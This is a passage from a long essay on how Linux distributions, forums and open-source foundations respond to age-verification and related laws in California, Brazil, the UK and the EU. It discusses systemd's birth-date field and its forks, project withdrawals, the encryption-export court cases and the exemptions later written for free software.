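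By late May, systemd's release notes gave a different reason for the field: it matched other systems for storing user information, such as LDAP, which many organisations use for staff accounts. That may be a real benefit, but the contributor's original explanation leaves little doubt about what prompted the work. The field came out in version 261 in June, and Help Net Security's *The systemd 261 release brings a software TPM, new OS installer* (2026) covered the release that month.

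The field is an odd case of minimal compliance. It forces nobody to do anything, so it is less intrusive than Rainbolt's proposal, but it can hold a complete birth date even though the act calls for applications to receive only an age bracket. Opponents saw it as the first piece of a surveillance system, and some targeted the contributor, who received death threats and had private information published online, according to Ageless Linux (2026), a protest project that itself opposes the field. The contributor then suggested moving the age question into Calamares, an installer that many distributions use, with a setting that each distribution could leave off.

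### Liberated systemd and Ageless Linux

Jeffrey Sardina, an AI researcher at Trinity College Dublin, started a fork called Liberated systemd three days after systemd added its birth date field. The fork removes the field, the command for setting it, and the related tests and documentation, and otherwise follows the original. An application that looks for a birth date gets an error. Sardina chose this over supplying a false date because he wanted to stop applications from assuming the information would be available.

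The removal took very little work. Rudra (2026), in *Someone Forked Systemd to Strip Out Its Age Verification Support*, found that the fork differed from the original in just 12 files. On 23 March, two days after the fork began, it was already 37 changes behind the original. Sardina published his first formal release as version 261, shortly after the official one. Borisov, in *Someone Forked systemd Over Its New Birth Date Field*, advised most users against using the fork, since a faulty copy of systemd can stop a computer from starting. Sardina recommends trying it in a virtual machine first.

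Ageless Linux instead uses a script that leaves systemd's birth date field in place and either blanks it or sets it to 1 January 1970 for everyone, which would make every user 57 when the act takes effect. Its founder, John McCardle, also wants to break the law. *Ageless Linux*, a post on the blog werd.io, quotes the project's description of a children's computer that "costs less than lunch" and is designed to fall within every part of the act's scope while ignoring its requirements. McCardle noted that the state could charge him $7,500 for each child who used his system, and asked for donations in case he needed a lawyer.

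Sardina is forking, while McCardle is refusing to comply and using modified software to do it. McCardle's project could have led to a court ruling on whether the act covers a volunteer's operating system, whereas work on Liberated systemd would not. But California could not fine him under its act before January 2027, and the exemption for open-source systems may mean that the act's requirements don't apply to him.

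### What it costs to keep a fork going

Systemd keeps changing, so Sardina has to bring its changes into his fork at least weekly, then check that the result builds and can start a virtual machine. The best public record of this work is in the Arch User Repository, where users of the Arch Linux distribution share instructions for building software. Between 12 April and 30 September, the revision count in the package's version number rose from 87,873 to 91,989. That is about 4,100 changes in 171 days, or 24 a day, nearly all of which must have come from the original project.

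Most of them cause Sardina no trouble, since the birth date code is separate from almost everything else in systemd. But any of them can break the fork or its packaging. Comments in Arch User Repository's *systemd-liberated-libs-git* (2026) give several examples. In April a user got error messages when shutting down containers, which the packager attributed to a fix that Sardina had not yet merged. In July the build failed because the original project had changed a default setting. It failed again in September because the build instructions used an option that no longer existed, and the packager took nine days to fix it.

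None of these problems involved birth dates. Someone who wanted to avoid one optional field had to deal with changes to logging directories and build options. By July the packager had moved to a distribution without systemd and was asking for someone else to take over, but was still maintaining the package at the end of September.

Sardina doesn't plan to write his own security fixes, so his users depend on systemd's maintainers to find and repair flaws and on him to merge the repairs. This keeps his workload down, but he still relies on the maintainers for nearly everything other than the decision his fork was meant to reject.

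Starting a fork takes one click on GitHub, and Ageless Linux counted at least eleven that appeared after systemd accepted the field. Most made a single change and were never updated again. Only two, Liberated systemd and sonicd, were keeping up with systemd, and sonicd took its code from Liberated systemd rather than doing the merging alone.

There is little sign that many people run these forks. Liberated systemd had 719 stars on GitHub in April, but people can star a project to bookmark it or show sympathy without running it. In the spring, Arch User Repository's *systemd-liberated-git* (2026) had 15 votes from users and a popularity score of 9.86, which gives more weight to recent votes. By November it had 17 votes and its score had fallen to 0.93. People can install a package without voting for it, so these figures do not measure total use, but they suggest that interest faded soon after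 the argument in March. The repository's page also lists more than 2,000 programs that require the package, but they need systemd's libraries and would work equally well with the official version.

No major distribution had adopted the fork when Ageless Linux surveyed them. Garuda Linux refused to implement age verification but kept the ordinary systemd because it considered an unused field harmless. OpenMandriva wasn't worried about the field either. Both are independent projects that might have been expected to switch to the fork. Their decisions not to are better evidence than the vote counts, since a distribution's choice affects all its users.

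### Why most projects take what they are given

A few large projects make most of the technical decisions for Linux. In *How Linux and BSD Distros Are Responding to the New Age Verification*, Prakash (2026) notes that much of the Linux world descends from Debian, Arch, Ubuntu and Red Hat's distributions. In March, elementary OS, which builds on Ubuntu, seemed to be relying on Ubuntu's solution, and people at NixOS were waiting to see what larger distributions did. Prakash expected Linux Mint to follow Ubuntu too, though Mint hadn't made a statement.

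Small projects have practical reasons to keep an age interface they inherit from upstream. A team of five volunteers can't write its own startup software, desktop and sandbox, so it takes them from upstream and works on whatever makes its distribution different. If the upstream version contains an age interface, keeping it takes no extra work, while removing it means maintaining a patch for every new release and possibly repairing applications that depend on it. The volunteers may strongly oppose the law and still decide that removing the interface isn't worth their time.

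Sharing a component does not by itself make every distribution comply. Every distribution that uses systemd 261 has a field for a birth date, but somebody still has to ask for the date. System76 ignores the field and Garuda has no use for it. Whether the installer asks their age affects users most, and each distribution can decide that for itself unless it also inherits its installer. An anonymous protester on Ubuntu's forum seems to have understood this. The post *Ubuntu must not implement OS-level age verification or age signaling* demanded that Ubuntu keep age checks out of the installer as well as out of systemd, xdg-desktop-portal and the service that manages accounts.

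### Whether forking defeats a mandate

Open-source developers often assume that a law can't force an unwanted feature on them, because somebody will always fork the software and remove it. This happened with systemd. Sardina had a fork without the field, called Liberated systemd, within three days, and it is still available.

Their gain is modest, though, because users of ordinary systemd can leave the field blank, and under the act as signed they could have claimed to be 18. Sardina answers that each fork makes it harder for application developers to count on an age interface being there. That could work if a large share of computers lacked one. But developers can ignore a fork with few users. If Richell was right about how developers treat a missing signal, those users would get the version of the internet meant for young children, and McCardle's false birth date would serve them better.

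Forking doesn't remove the legal duty either. A distribution that replaced systemd with Sardina's version would still be developing an operating system, so under the original text it would have had to ask for users' ages. MidnightBSD, a small operating system, went further and changed its licence to exclude Californians from desktop use.

The act was meant to tell app developers when a child was using a device that a parent had set up. Most such devices run systems from Apple, Google or Microsoft, which their owners can't fork to remove the age question. Most Linux users will probably keep the default too, as most people did with weak browser encryption in the 1990s. Even if a few thousand determined adults switched to Liberated systemd, California could still get nearly everything it wanted. A government trying to keep a dangerous AI capability out of everyone's hands could tolerate far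 fewer exceptions, because a handful of people with an unrestricted copy could be enough to cause the harm.

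## Refusing to comply and withdrawing from a jurisdiction

Instead of adding an age question or forking, some projects announced that they would ignore the law or told people in the affected places to stop using their software. Projects that refuse to comply keep those users but risk a penalty, while projects that withdraw give them up in the hope that the law will no longer apply. Several projects fell between the two, mostly because they announced more than they carried out on their servers.

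### Omarchy, Garuda and Adenix

The most prominent refusal came from David Heinemeier Hansson, a Danish programmer who created the web framework Ruby on Rails and, more recently, Omarchy, a distribution based on Arch Linux. Prakash reports that Hansson had no plans to respond to California's age-signal act, AB 1043, and dismissed it with an insult. He argued that nobody could enforce the act on Linux, according to *Age Verification Laws Are Coming for Your OS. Linux Doesn't Care*, an essay by a system administrator in Brazil.

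That argument is more convincing for Debian than for Omarchy. Heinemeier Hansson is famous and co-owns 37signals, an American software company, so California's Attorney General would know whom to sue and could probably collect. By announcing his refusal, he also made it harder to claim that a violation was merely negligent, and the act's maximum penalty is three times as high for intentional violations. If 200 Californian children used Omarchy, the announcement could raise the penalty from $500,000 to $1.5 million, though there may be fewer child users because Omarchy caters to programmers.

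Garuda, another Arch-based distribution, also refused to implement age verification. It considers systemd's unused birth date field harmless, but the law may still require Garuda to ask its users' ages. Its risk depends mostly on where its developers live and what they own there, since it has no founder as well known as Omarchy's.

Accounts of Adenix, a smaller distribution, differ. Prakash counts it among the refusers because it declared on a Debian mailing list that it would not implement age checks, which he describes as a stand on principle. Linux Magazine's *Some Linux Distros Skirt Age Verification Laws* reports that Adenix forbids residents of any state with a law like California's from using its distributions. Both accounts could be true, since a developer can decline to write a feature and also forbid use of the software where the law requires that feature. But if Adenix still supplies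 Californians, it risks the same penalties as Omarchy, whereas if it has actually stopped, it has given up those users instead.

Refusing can also attract users. Prakash expected some distributions, old and new, to advertise their lack of age verification to set themselves apart. A small project could gain more users from that publicity than it might lose in California.

None of these projects has broken the Californian act yet, because it hasn't taken effect, and the open-source exemption may mean it never applies to them. It is easy to refuse a law that isn't in force, so these announcements are weak evidence of what the same people would do after a letter from the Attorney General.

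### MidnightBSD's licence clause

MidnightBSD, a small operating system descended from FreeBSD, tried to withdraw from California through its licence. Under a new clause quoted by Linux Magazine, California residents "are not authorized to use MidnightBSD for desktop use" in the state from 1 January 2027. The project's lead called this a temporary measure until there was a better solution, and argued that age verification was impractical for open-source operating systems. But the Californian act only requires the system to ask for an age, so his argument applies better to stricter laws.

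MidnightBSD's clause fails the Open Source Definition because it discriminates against a group of people, the residents of California, and against a field of use, the desktop. A distribution that follows Debian's guidelines could not accept software under that licence as free. MidnightBSD also could not take back permissions it had already given, so anyone with an older copy could keep using it under the older terms. Californians could get much of the same code from FreeBSD, whose licence has no such restriction.

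The clause also probably would not have put MidnightBSD beyond the reach of the act. Even if the project said it no longer licensed its desktop to Californians, it would still be developing an operating system, which is enough to make it a provider. A judge might accept a serious effort to keep Californians out as proof that the project wasn't supplying them, but a sentence in a licence file is not much of an effort if the server still lets anyone download the software. In that case, MidnightBSD would be closer to refusing to comply than to withdrawing from California.

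The clause had little purpose left after legislators voted to exempt open-source systems. It is unclear whether MidnightBSD has deleted it. If it stays, it will be as obsolete as the ban on the South African police that Bruce Perens described.

### Brazil's Digital ECA

Brazil is a better test because its law is stricter and already in force. The Digital Statute for Children and Adolescents (Digital ECA), Law 15.211 of 17 September 2025, took effect on 17 March 2026. It applies to domestic and foreign providers if their product is available in Brazil and either targets minors or is likely to reach them, according to the law firm Mayer Brown in *Enforcement of Brazil's ECA Digital introduces new obligations for companies* (2026).

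A product is likely to reach minors if it probably appeals to them, they can access it fairly easily, and it poses a significant risk to their privacy, safety or development. Mayer Brown notes that it is unclear whether all three conditions must hold. This matters a lot for Linux because any teenager can download a distribution, and some clearly want to, but an operating system with no feed or chat poses a less obvious risk to them. The official text from the Câmara dos Deputados (2025), Brazil's lower house, excludes functions essential to the internet, such as open protocols and technical standards, but it is hard to argue that an operating system is a protocol because it uses them.

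Brazil's data protection agency, ANPD, enforces the law. Its *Perguntas e respostas sobre o ECA Digital* (2026), a set of official answers issued the day after the law took effect, states that operating systems and app stores must check users' ages and pass the information to applications. An application can then block the download or ask for a parent's permission. The document doesn't mention free software.

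Brazil, unlike California, does not accept whatever birth date a user types. Mayer Brown reads the law as expressly prohibiting mere self-declaration, and ANPD's preliminary guidelines of 20 March describe self-declaration as insufficient on its own. The official answers are slightly less clear about operating systems. They state that self-declaration is invalid in general, but their example is an adult website that asks visitors whether they are 18, and they apply the explicit ban to suppliers of products that minors may not have. For operating systems, they require a check but don't specify a method.

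ANPD can issue a warning or a fine of up to 10% of the corporate group's Brazilian revenue in the previous year. Only a court can suspend a service or ban it from the country. For providers without revenue, the law sets a fine of R$10 to R$1,000 per registered user, up to R$50 million per violation. A distribution with no revenue and no registered users would seem to owe nothing under either formula. If the agency counted forum accounts as registered users, a project with 20,000 of them would face a fine of at least R$200,000.

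Foreign companies must also appoint a legal representative in Brazil, who receives court papers and answers to the authorities. This gives the authorities a point of control they didn't have before. Google can hire a law firm in São Paulo, but it is unclear who would sign the appointment for an informal group of volunteers. Anyone in Brazil who agreed to serve would have to answer to the authorities on behalf of people they might never have met.

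### How projects responded to the Brazilian law

In March, Linuxiac's *Linux Distributions Begin Blocking Brazil Access Over New Digital Law* reported that Arch Linux 32, a volunteer project that keeps Arch Linux running on old 32-bit computers the main project no longer supports, was restricting access from Brazil. The article also named Bazzite, a distribution based on Fedora, as one that had blocked Brazil or was considering it. A reader replied with a link to Bazzite's statement that the block was caused by a misconfigured content delivery network. Other readers wrote that Arch, Debian and Ubuntu still worked from Brazil. Arch Linux 32 is therefore the only clear case of a deliberate block, although the headline refers to several distributions.

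FreeBSD's users debated what their project should do. On 5 March one of them, signing as Vince, set out two options in *Practical suggestions for resolving the Brazilian problem* (2026). One was to block downloads of the system and its packages in Brazil. He thought this would alienate Brazilian users but was the quickest solution with 11 days left.

Vince's alternative was to change pkg, the program that installs and updates FreeBSD software. If pkg detected a Brazilian network address, it would ask for the email address of an adult responsible for the computer and refuse to install or update anything until that person entered a code sent by email. Users would share 256 codes, one for each possible value of the last eight bits of a network address, and FreeBSD would replace them every quarter. Vince acknowledged that somebody could publish the whole list, but pkg would show the email address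 on file every time it ran. He argued that if the address was fake, the authorities would have to find the administrator who had entered it.

The scheme handles blame cleverly, but it doesn't check anyone's age. A 14-year-old with an email account could pass, and under Brazil's law, merely claiming to be an adult is not enough. The scheme would also stop a computer from receiving security fixes until someone responded. These were one user's suggestions, and the FreeBSD project had not adopted them.

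Manjaro, another distribution based on Arch, leaned towards a warning. In *Notice*, Philm told users that the project was discussing an installer message with BigLinux, a Brazilian distribution. The message would say that an adult must install and maintain the system, and that a minor's account must have no administrator rights and no access to Flatpak, a popular way of installing applications. He also mentioned adding a ready-made account type for minors. He thought that going much beyond a warning would violate Brazil's data protection law, but said he wasn't a lawyer.

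BigLinux went further and wrote parental controls that let an adult limit a child's applications, web browsing and screen time, and that keep all the data on the family's computer. In BigLinux's *Comunicado à Comunidade*, a volunteer developer explains that the project worked with a lawyer on its team, and criticises other projects' "theatrical" blocks. The adult who sets up the machine picks the child's age range, and BigLinux maintains that this satisfies Article 12, the law's article on operating systems. That reading is generous, since the law distrusts self-declaration, but it is not absurd, because the adult is declaring someone else's age and presumably knows the child.

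The project's maintainer, Bruno Gonçalves, hated adding the controls. He called them the hardest program he had ever built, though not for technical reasons. He had published his first website at 12 and released BigLinux at 17, and he thought children growing up under such laws could not become programmers the way he had. But BigLinux is a Brazilian project and could hardly withdraw from Brazil, so it had few alternatives. It complied and asked for the law to be revised.

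### What the regulator did next

The main decree implementing the law came out on 18 March. Mayer Brown's summary covers topics including loot boxes in games, generative AI and child influencers, but mentions no special rule for free operating systems.

ANPD's timetable was more reassuring. According to ANPD's *Eca Digital (English)* (2026), the first phase gives priority to app stores and "proprietary operating systems", because a few companies dominate those markets and acting on them can affect many services. TeleSíntese's *ECA Digital* (2026) reported that monitoring began on 10 June with Apple, Google and Microsoft, which had until July to send documents showing how they checked users' ages.

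The word "proprietary" sets a priority but exempts no one. ANPD says it can act at any time on a complaint or a high-risk violation. It had been monitoring 37 companies since the second half of 2025, and a Linuxiac reader claimed that Canonical was on the list for an audit. If so, that would fit the agency's approach, since Canonical has a legal seat, revenue and lawyers.

Others sought separate treatment for free software. In its *NOTA PÚBLICA sobre o impacto do ECA Digital em sistemas operacionais*, Brazil's Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), whose members come from government, business, academia and civil society, asked ANPD to distinguish more explicitly between proprietary and free systems and to consider what each supplier could actually do. The committee pointed out that an operating system mainly lets someone run a machine, while a platform brings together services and manages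 its users' data. TeleSíntese's *CGI.br propõe gradação regulatória para aplicação do ECA Digital* (2026) covered the request on 6 July. The Open Source Initiative's *Engaging on Age Attestation Policy in Brazil* describes similar comments that the organisation submitted with help from GitHub and a Brazilian university centre.

In late October ANPD published its guide to who must comply. The guide includes operating systems, according to *Nem apps para adultos escapam* (Mozelli, 2026). The committee's request therefore seems to have had at most a partial effect, and a volunteer distribution can't safely assume that the law doesn't apply to it.

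There is no sign that ANPD had penalised any open-source project by early December 2026. It plans to start enforcing the new law in January 2027. The agency did fine TikTok R$153.7 million in August, but under the older data protection law (ANPD, 2026). Arch Linux 32 therefore withdrew to avoid a risk that has not yet materialised for any similar project. Its volunteers could not have known that in March, and blocking access costs a small team much less than hiring a lawyer.

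### Forums and social networks run by volunteers

People who run online services have more reason to worry than people who publish software. The UK's Online Safety Act requires services where users can see each other's posts to assess the risk of illegal content and take steps to reduce it. These duties took effect in March 2025, and small services have no general exemption. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine a service up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, so the £18 million maximum applies even to a hobby forum with no revenue.

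Ofcom would be very unlikely to demand anything like that from a hobbyist, but the number frightened people. In December 2024 Dee Kitchen, who ran the cycling forum London Fixed Gear and Single Speed and hundreds of smaller forums, announced that they would all close before the duties began. Kitchen was worried about being personally liable for a fine, with no company to pay it. Members later arranged to keep the cycling forum going. A volunteer-run forum for hamster owners also closed and sent its members to Instagram, which is run by Meta.

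Other operators stayed open and did the paperwork. Neil Brown, an English internet lawyer, published free guidance for people running small services, including servers for Mastodon, a social network made up of thousands of independently run servers that exchange posts. Each server is a separate service, so British law puts the duties on whoever runs it. Someone who runs a server for 50 friends in Leeds has to do a risk assessment, but programmers who only write Mastodon's code do not.

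Foreign services can block visitors from the UK, as the AI model hub Civitai did. This seems to work legally, since by October 2025 Ofcom had ended investigations into several file-sharing services after they blocked UK access.

A Mississippi law requires social media services to verify every user's age and get a parent's consent for those under 18, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. On 14 August 2025 the US Supreme Court declined to stop the state from enforcing the law while a lawsuit continued. Eight days later Bluesky, a social network run by a small American company, blocked access from Mississippi. It argued that the law would make it collect sensitive information from everyone and track which users were children, and that building such a system would take too much of its team's time. Bluesky had accepted Britain's age checks, which applied only to some content and features.

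The block cut off some people in other states because their mobile networks routed traffic through Mississippi. It covered only Bluesky's own app, so people in Mississippi could still reach the same posts through other developers' apps built on its open protocol.

Mastodon's founder, Eugen Rochko, correctly replied that nobody could decide to block Mississippi on behalf of the whole network. But the non-profit organisation that develops Mastodon also runs mastodon.social, one of the largest servers, and could decide for that one. The organisation later said that it had no means of verifying ages on its services, and that it didn't want to block network addresses because people travel. Its software lets a server set a minimum age for new accounts, but relies on what people enter and doesn't store it. Mastodon said that each server's operator must decide how to respond, but its own response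 for mastodon.social came close to a refusal, which left an identifiable organisation bearing the risk.

### Code keeps working after its authors leave

Mastodon illustrates the difference between publishing code and running a service because the organisation does both. If a court shut down mastodon.social, its users would immediately lose access. If a court ordered the organisation to stop publishing Mastodon's code, thousands of other servers would keep running the copies they already had. The essay from Belo Horizonte relies on the same fact when it argues that Linux is immune to laws written for a single vendor such as Apple, because no company controls all of Linux.

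Each distribution has at least one update server that a government could threaten, so the claim that none exists goes a little too far. An installed system gradually becomes unsafe without security fixes. In Vince's plan for FreeBSD, existing computers would keep working but could not update until somebody entered a code. A distribution is therefore partly a service, but an unusually easy one to replace. Debian's users can switch to another mirror, and somebody who builds FreeBSD packages on a private server doesn't need the project's servers. Vince would have left such private servers alone, on the theory that whoever ran one was the distributor.

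For the same reasons, a project's software remains available in a jurisdiction after the project withdraws. The essay lists mirrors, virtual private networks (VPNs), BitTorrent and hand-carried copies as ways around a block on downloads. A VPN makes a user appear to be in another country, and demand for VPNs in Florida rose by 1,150% in the week that the state's age law for adult sites took effect. One Brazilian reader of Linuxiac pointed out that the Federal University of Paraná, which hosts a major collection of open-source mirrors inside Brazil, had ignored the controversy.

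Withdrawal can still protect the people who run a project, which is usually why they do it. If Arch Linux 32 stops sending files to Brazil, ANPD has a much weaker case that the project supplies the country, even if all its Brazilian users get the software from somebody else. But the risk may pass to whoever distributes the files instead. A Brazilian university that mirrors them has an address, a budget and officials who must answer letters from the government, so it would be a better target than the volunteers who withdrew.

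Most of the remaining harm falls on users, especially those with the least technical knowledge. An experienced administrator can find a mirror in minutes, but a family with an old 32-bit laptop may see only an error message, or miss security updates without noticing. One Brazilian commented on Linuxiac's article that his government perhaps didn't deserve good software, but that he still wanted it.

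The Brazilian government loses almost nothing when a small distribution leaves, so it has little reason to change the law. A departure by Google or Microsoft would matter more, but they have revenue in Brazil to protect and were sending their documents to ANPD. Children gain nothing from a block either. A Brazilian parent who wants to limit a child's screen time on Linux can use the program that Gonçalves was unhappy to write, and other distributions are free to copy it.

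## Changing the law through courts and exemptions

BigLinux complied with Brazil's law and asked for it to be revised. Such requests sometimes succeed. American encryption controls, an EU law on product security and California's age-signal act all threatened open-source developers at first. Officials or legislators then rewrote the rules to spare most of them, though some duties remained in each case. Lawsuits helped change the encryption controls, and lobbying changed the other two laws.

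### Bernstein and the argument that code is speech

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, noticed that American export rules restricted ciphers but not one-way hash functions, which reduce a message to a short fingerprint. He thought this was absurd because anyone can build a cipher from a hash function, and he wrote a program called Snuffle to demonstrate this. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he could publish Snuffle, and the department classified it as a munition.

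The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group in San Francisco, represented him in a lawsuit that began in 1995. The department then said that he could publish his academic paper about Snuffle and that only the program needed a licence.

Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the federal trial court in San Francisco ruled for Bernstein three times. In April 1996 she held that source code is speech under the First Amendment. That December she struck down the State Department's licensing of encryption code, and in August 1997 she did the same to the Commerce Department rules that had replaced it. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed with her by two votes to one. The panel's argument went roughly as follows:

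1. People read source code as well as run it. Cryptographers use it to explain their ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations.
2. The First Amendment protects scientific expression, and source code does not lose that protection because a computer can also execute it.
3. The export rules made authors get an official's permission before they published encryption source code online. This was a prior restraint, meaning a restriction that applies before anyone has spoken.
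4. The government may license speech in advance only with strict safeguards. Officials need clear standards and a short deadline, and a court must be able to review a refusal promptly.
5. The export rules lacked these safeguards. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought that national security or foreign policy required it, an applicant's internal appeal had no firm deadline, and no court could review the result.
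6. The rules were therefore unconstitutional as they applied to encryption source code.

The government mostly attacked the second premise. It argued that source code is a working part of a machine, and that the rules targeted what the code does, not any idea it expresses. The majority replied that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that this could not give officials the power to license speech. The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, thought people export encryption code mainly to encrypt and only occasionally to teach. He would have let Bernstein challenge how the rules applied to him, but not the whole scheme.

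The dissent has a point, since most people who downloaded PGP never read its code. But the majority's argument requires only that a licensing scheme give officials wide discretion over something that some people write in order to communicate. The ruling was narrower than its reputation suggests. It did not cover compiled programs, and it left open whether the government could license source code under a scheme with proper deadlines and court review.

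The ruling did not last long enough to matter as precedent. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the May opinion. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing, and the appeals court sent the case back to Patel. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still unconstitutional. In 2003, after the government said it would not enforce some of them against work like his, Patel dismissed the case and invited him to return if the government made a concrete threat. Her earlier rulings still stand, but a trial judge's decisions do not bind other judges.

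Peter Junger's case produced an appellate ruling that did survive. Junger taught law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio and wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department let him export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but required a licence for the same code in electronic form. A trial judge sided with the department in 1998, reasoning that source code is mostly functional. The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley* in April 2000. It compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate.

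The Sixth Circuit's decision binds federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee on whether source code is protected speech. It did not settle whether the government may require a licence to export source code. The court held that judges should weigh the restriction on speech against national security, and that the government would have to show that the harm it feared was real. It then returned the case to the trial court because the rules had changed. Bernstein's first two premises therefore have some binding authority, at least in those four states, but no surviving appellate decision covers the rest of his argument.

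### A notice instead of a licence

In January 2000, the Commerce Department made an exception for encryption source code that was publicly available and that companies could build products on without paying a royalty. Publishers of such code no longer needed permission and only had to send the department a copy or the code's web address by the time they published it. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, also received the notice.

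This change allowed Debian to close its separate archive abroad, but the project first wanted to know how a volunteer could still break the rules. The exception originally did not mention compiled programs, which are what most Debian users install, but a revision in October 2000 added those that were free of charge. In July 2001, Thomsen advised Debian that one carefully worded notice would cover its whole archive and any later updates. A new program with encryption would need another notice, unless its upstream author had already sent one. Mirrors did not have to notify anyone. People of any nationality could send the notices, and a script could generate them, but the NSA required its copy on paper.

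Debian's process for accepting new packages caused a less obvious problem. A developer uploads a package to a queue, where it waits for the archive's administrators to approve it. Thomsen pointed out that the exception applied only to public code, so if the queue was private, Debian's developers would need export licences to use it. Debian could avoid this by making the queue public and sending the notice at that point.

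Companies that sold Debian could have legal duties that the project did not, even though Debian's guidelines require that anyone be allowed to sell copies. If a vendor put the compiled programs into a product and charged for it, the product was subject to the rules for commercial software, including a one-time technical review by the government.

The embargoes also remained, so Americans still could not knowingly send encryption to Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan, Syria or the parts of Afghanistan under Taliban control. Thomsen suggested that Debian consider checking each downloader's network address and blocking those countries. He also drafted a statement in which downloaders would promise that they were not in an embargoed country, and proposed putting it either in the licence or on a separate screen before the download. Adding it to the licence would have broken Debian's rule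 against licences that discriminate, but a separate screen would have left the licence unchanged.

Hartman feared that the law would be tightened. Thomsen couldn't rule this out, but he replied that controls had been loosening for a decade, and that if the trend reversed, Debian would have to change the archive or take it down. FreeS/WAN faced the same uncertainty and kept refusing American code.

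The controls kept loosening. By the time EFF wrote its guide to the rules for published code, source code could qualify under them even if its author charged companies a royalty for using it in products. The guide still describes notice to the government as compulsory, but most projects no longer have to give it. In March 2021, almost thirty years after Bernstein's first letter to the State Department, the Commerce Department dropped the requirement for published source code unless it uses non-standard cryptography, which mainly means proprietary or unpublished algorithms.

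### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in September 2022. It requires manufacturers of software and connected devices to design them securely, repair flaws during a support period and report serious problems to the authorities. Manufacturers that don't comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The proposal already excluded free software developed "outside the course of a commercial activity", but only in its preamble, and it described commercial activity so broadly that charging for technical support could count. A programmer who gave a library away and earned a few hundred euros a year helping companies install it might therefore have been classed as a manufacturer, with the same paperwork as a large company like Siemens.

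Foundations objected first. In April 2023 the Python Software Foundation, the American non-profit behind the Python programming language, warned that it could become liable for any product containing Python code, even though it had earned nothing from those products. That month, the Eclipse Foundation and about a dozen other open-source organisations complained in an open letter that legislators had not consulted them properly.

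In December 2023, Debian's developers voted to issue a public statement. They explained that Debian does not track who employs its contributors or who funds upstream projects, so it could not tell which of its packages were commercial. They also opposed a duty to report flaws to the authorities within 24 hours, before a fix might exist, partly because political activists depend on Debian for their safety. The EU's negotiators had already reached a political agreement on 30 November, so the foundations' earlier lobbying probably had more influence on the text.

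The final regulation, 2024/2847, became law in October 2024. It applies only to products supplied in the course of a commercial activity, and its preamble now explains that free software is outside this category if its developer does not make money from it. Developers may accept donations if they do not aim to make a profit. People who contribute code to a project they are not responsible for have no duties under the regulation, and uploading a program to a public repository does not by itself put it on the market. The student in Lisbon could therefore publish her photograph program without taking on any duties.

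Foundations were harder to classify, because many have staff and budgets and look after software that companies build into products. The regulation created a new role for them, the *open-source software steward*. A steward is a legal person, other than a manufacturer, that provides sustained support for developing particular free software intended for commercial use and keeps that software viable. The Eclipse Foundation is an obvious example. Debian can't be a steward because it is not a legal person. SPI might be one, although it does not direct Debian's technical work.

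A steward must write and document a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities when they ask, and encourage developers to report flaws voluntarily. If it takes part in developing the software, it must report flaws that attackers are already exploiting. It must also report severe security incidents on the servers it provides to developers. Authorities can order a steward to correct a failure, but they cannot fine it for any breach of the regulation.

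Most of the burden fell on companies that use open-source software in their products. A German company that puts the student's library in its routers must check that the library is safe to use. If the company finds a flaw in the library, it must tell the maintainer and repair the flaw in its own product. If it writes a fix, it must share the relevant code or documentation with the maintainer. Volunteers may gain from this, since companies have long taken free components without reporting back.

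Under the timetable adopted in 2024, only some of these duties are in force as of December 2026. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The security requirements for products start on 11 December 2027. Article 24, which sets out the steward's duties, has no earlier start date, so on a strict reading those duties, including the duty to report, also start in December 2027.

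### California's AB 1856

California changed its age-signal act much faster, though not originally because of open-source software. When Governor Newsom signed AB 1043 in October 2025, he asked legislators to fix problems that streaming services and video game companies had raised, such as families sharing one account. Assemblymember Buffy Wicks introduced AB 1856 the following February to fix them. An April analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doesn't mention free software. According to the analysis, the bill would exempt operating systems that "do not or are unable to" offer account setup, but this would not have helped Debian, whose installer creates a user account.

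Most people who objected on behalf of open source did so outside the formal process. Carl Richell of System76 posted that he had met Matt Ball, a Colorado state senator who co-authored a similar bill, and that Ball had suggested excluding open-source software. Richell hoped to move fast enough to influence California's amendments as well. CalMatters' list of organisations with positions on AB 1856 includes no open-source project, though it does include EFF as an opponent.

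The bill contained an exemption by 18 May. Under the final text, someone who distributes an operating system or an application does not count as an "operating system provider" if the licence lets recipients copy, change and redistribute the software. The Assembly passed the bill by 68 votes to 1 on 26 May. The Senate passed an amended version by 40 to 0 on 26 August, though the first entry for that vote gives 39. The Assembly accepted the changes the next day by 69 to 0.

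The exemption in AB 1856 is law. The enacted text shows that Governor Newsom approved the bill on 10 September 2026 and that it became Chapter 184 of the year's statutes. CalMatters reported that he signed 13 child-safety bills that day, including one that revises age-checking requirements, but did not give that bill's number.

After the Assembly's vote in May, EFF called the bill's exemption a definite win for open-source developers but continued to oppose the bill, which would then have extended age signals to web browsers and some websites. The Senate removed that extension on 1 July. Two weeks later, EFF withdrew its opposition in *A.B. 1856* (Alajaji, 2026), a letter to the chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee. EFF (2026) still considers the underlying act unconstitutional and argues that the fines will push companies to demand identity documents, which the act does not require.

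The exemption covers only one of the act's roles. App stores must still request the age signal and pass it on, and app developers must still ask for it, with no exception for free software. Debian's package archive still seems to fit the definition of an app store, but it would have no operating system provider to request a signal from, because Debian users no longer have one under the act. For an open-source game in Microsoft's store, however, Windows will send a signal and the game's developer will have to request it. EFF noticed this weakness in May and suggested that legislators clarify that the exemption also applies to applications.

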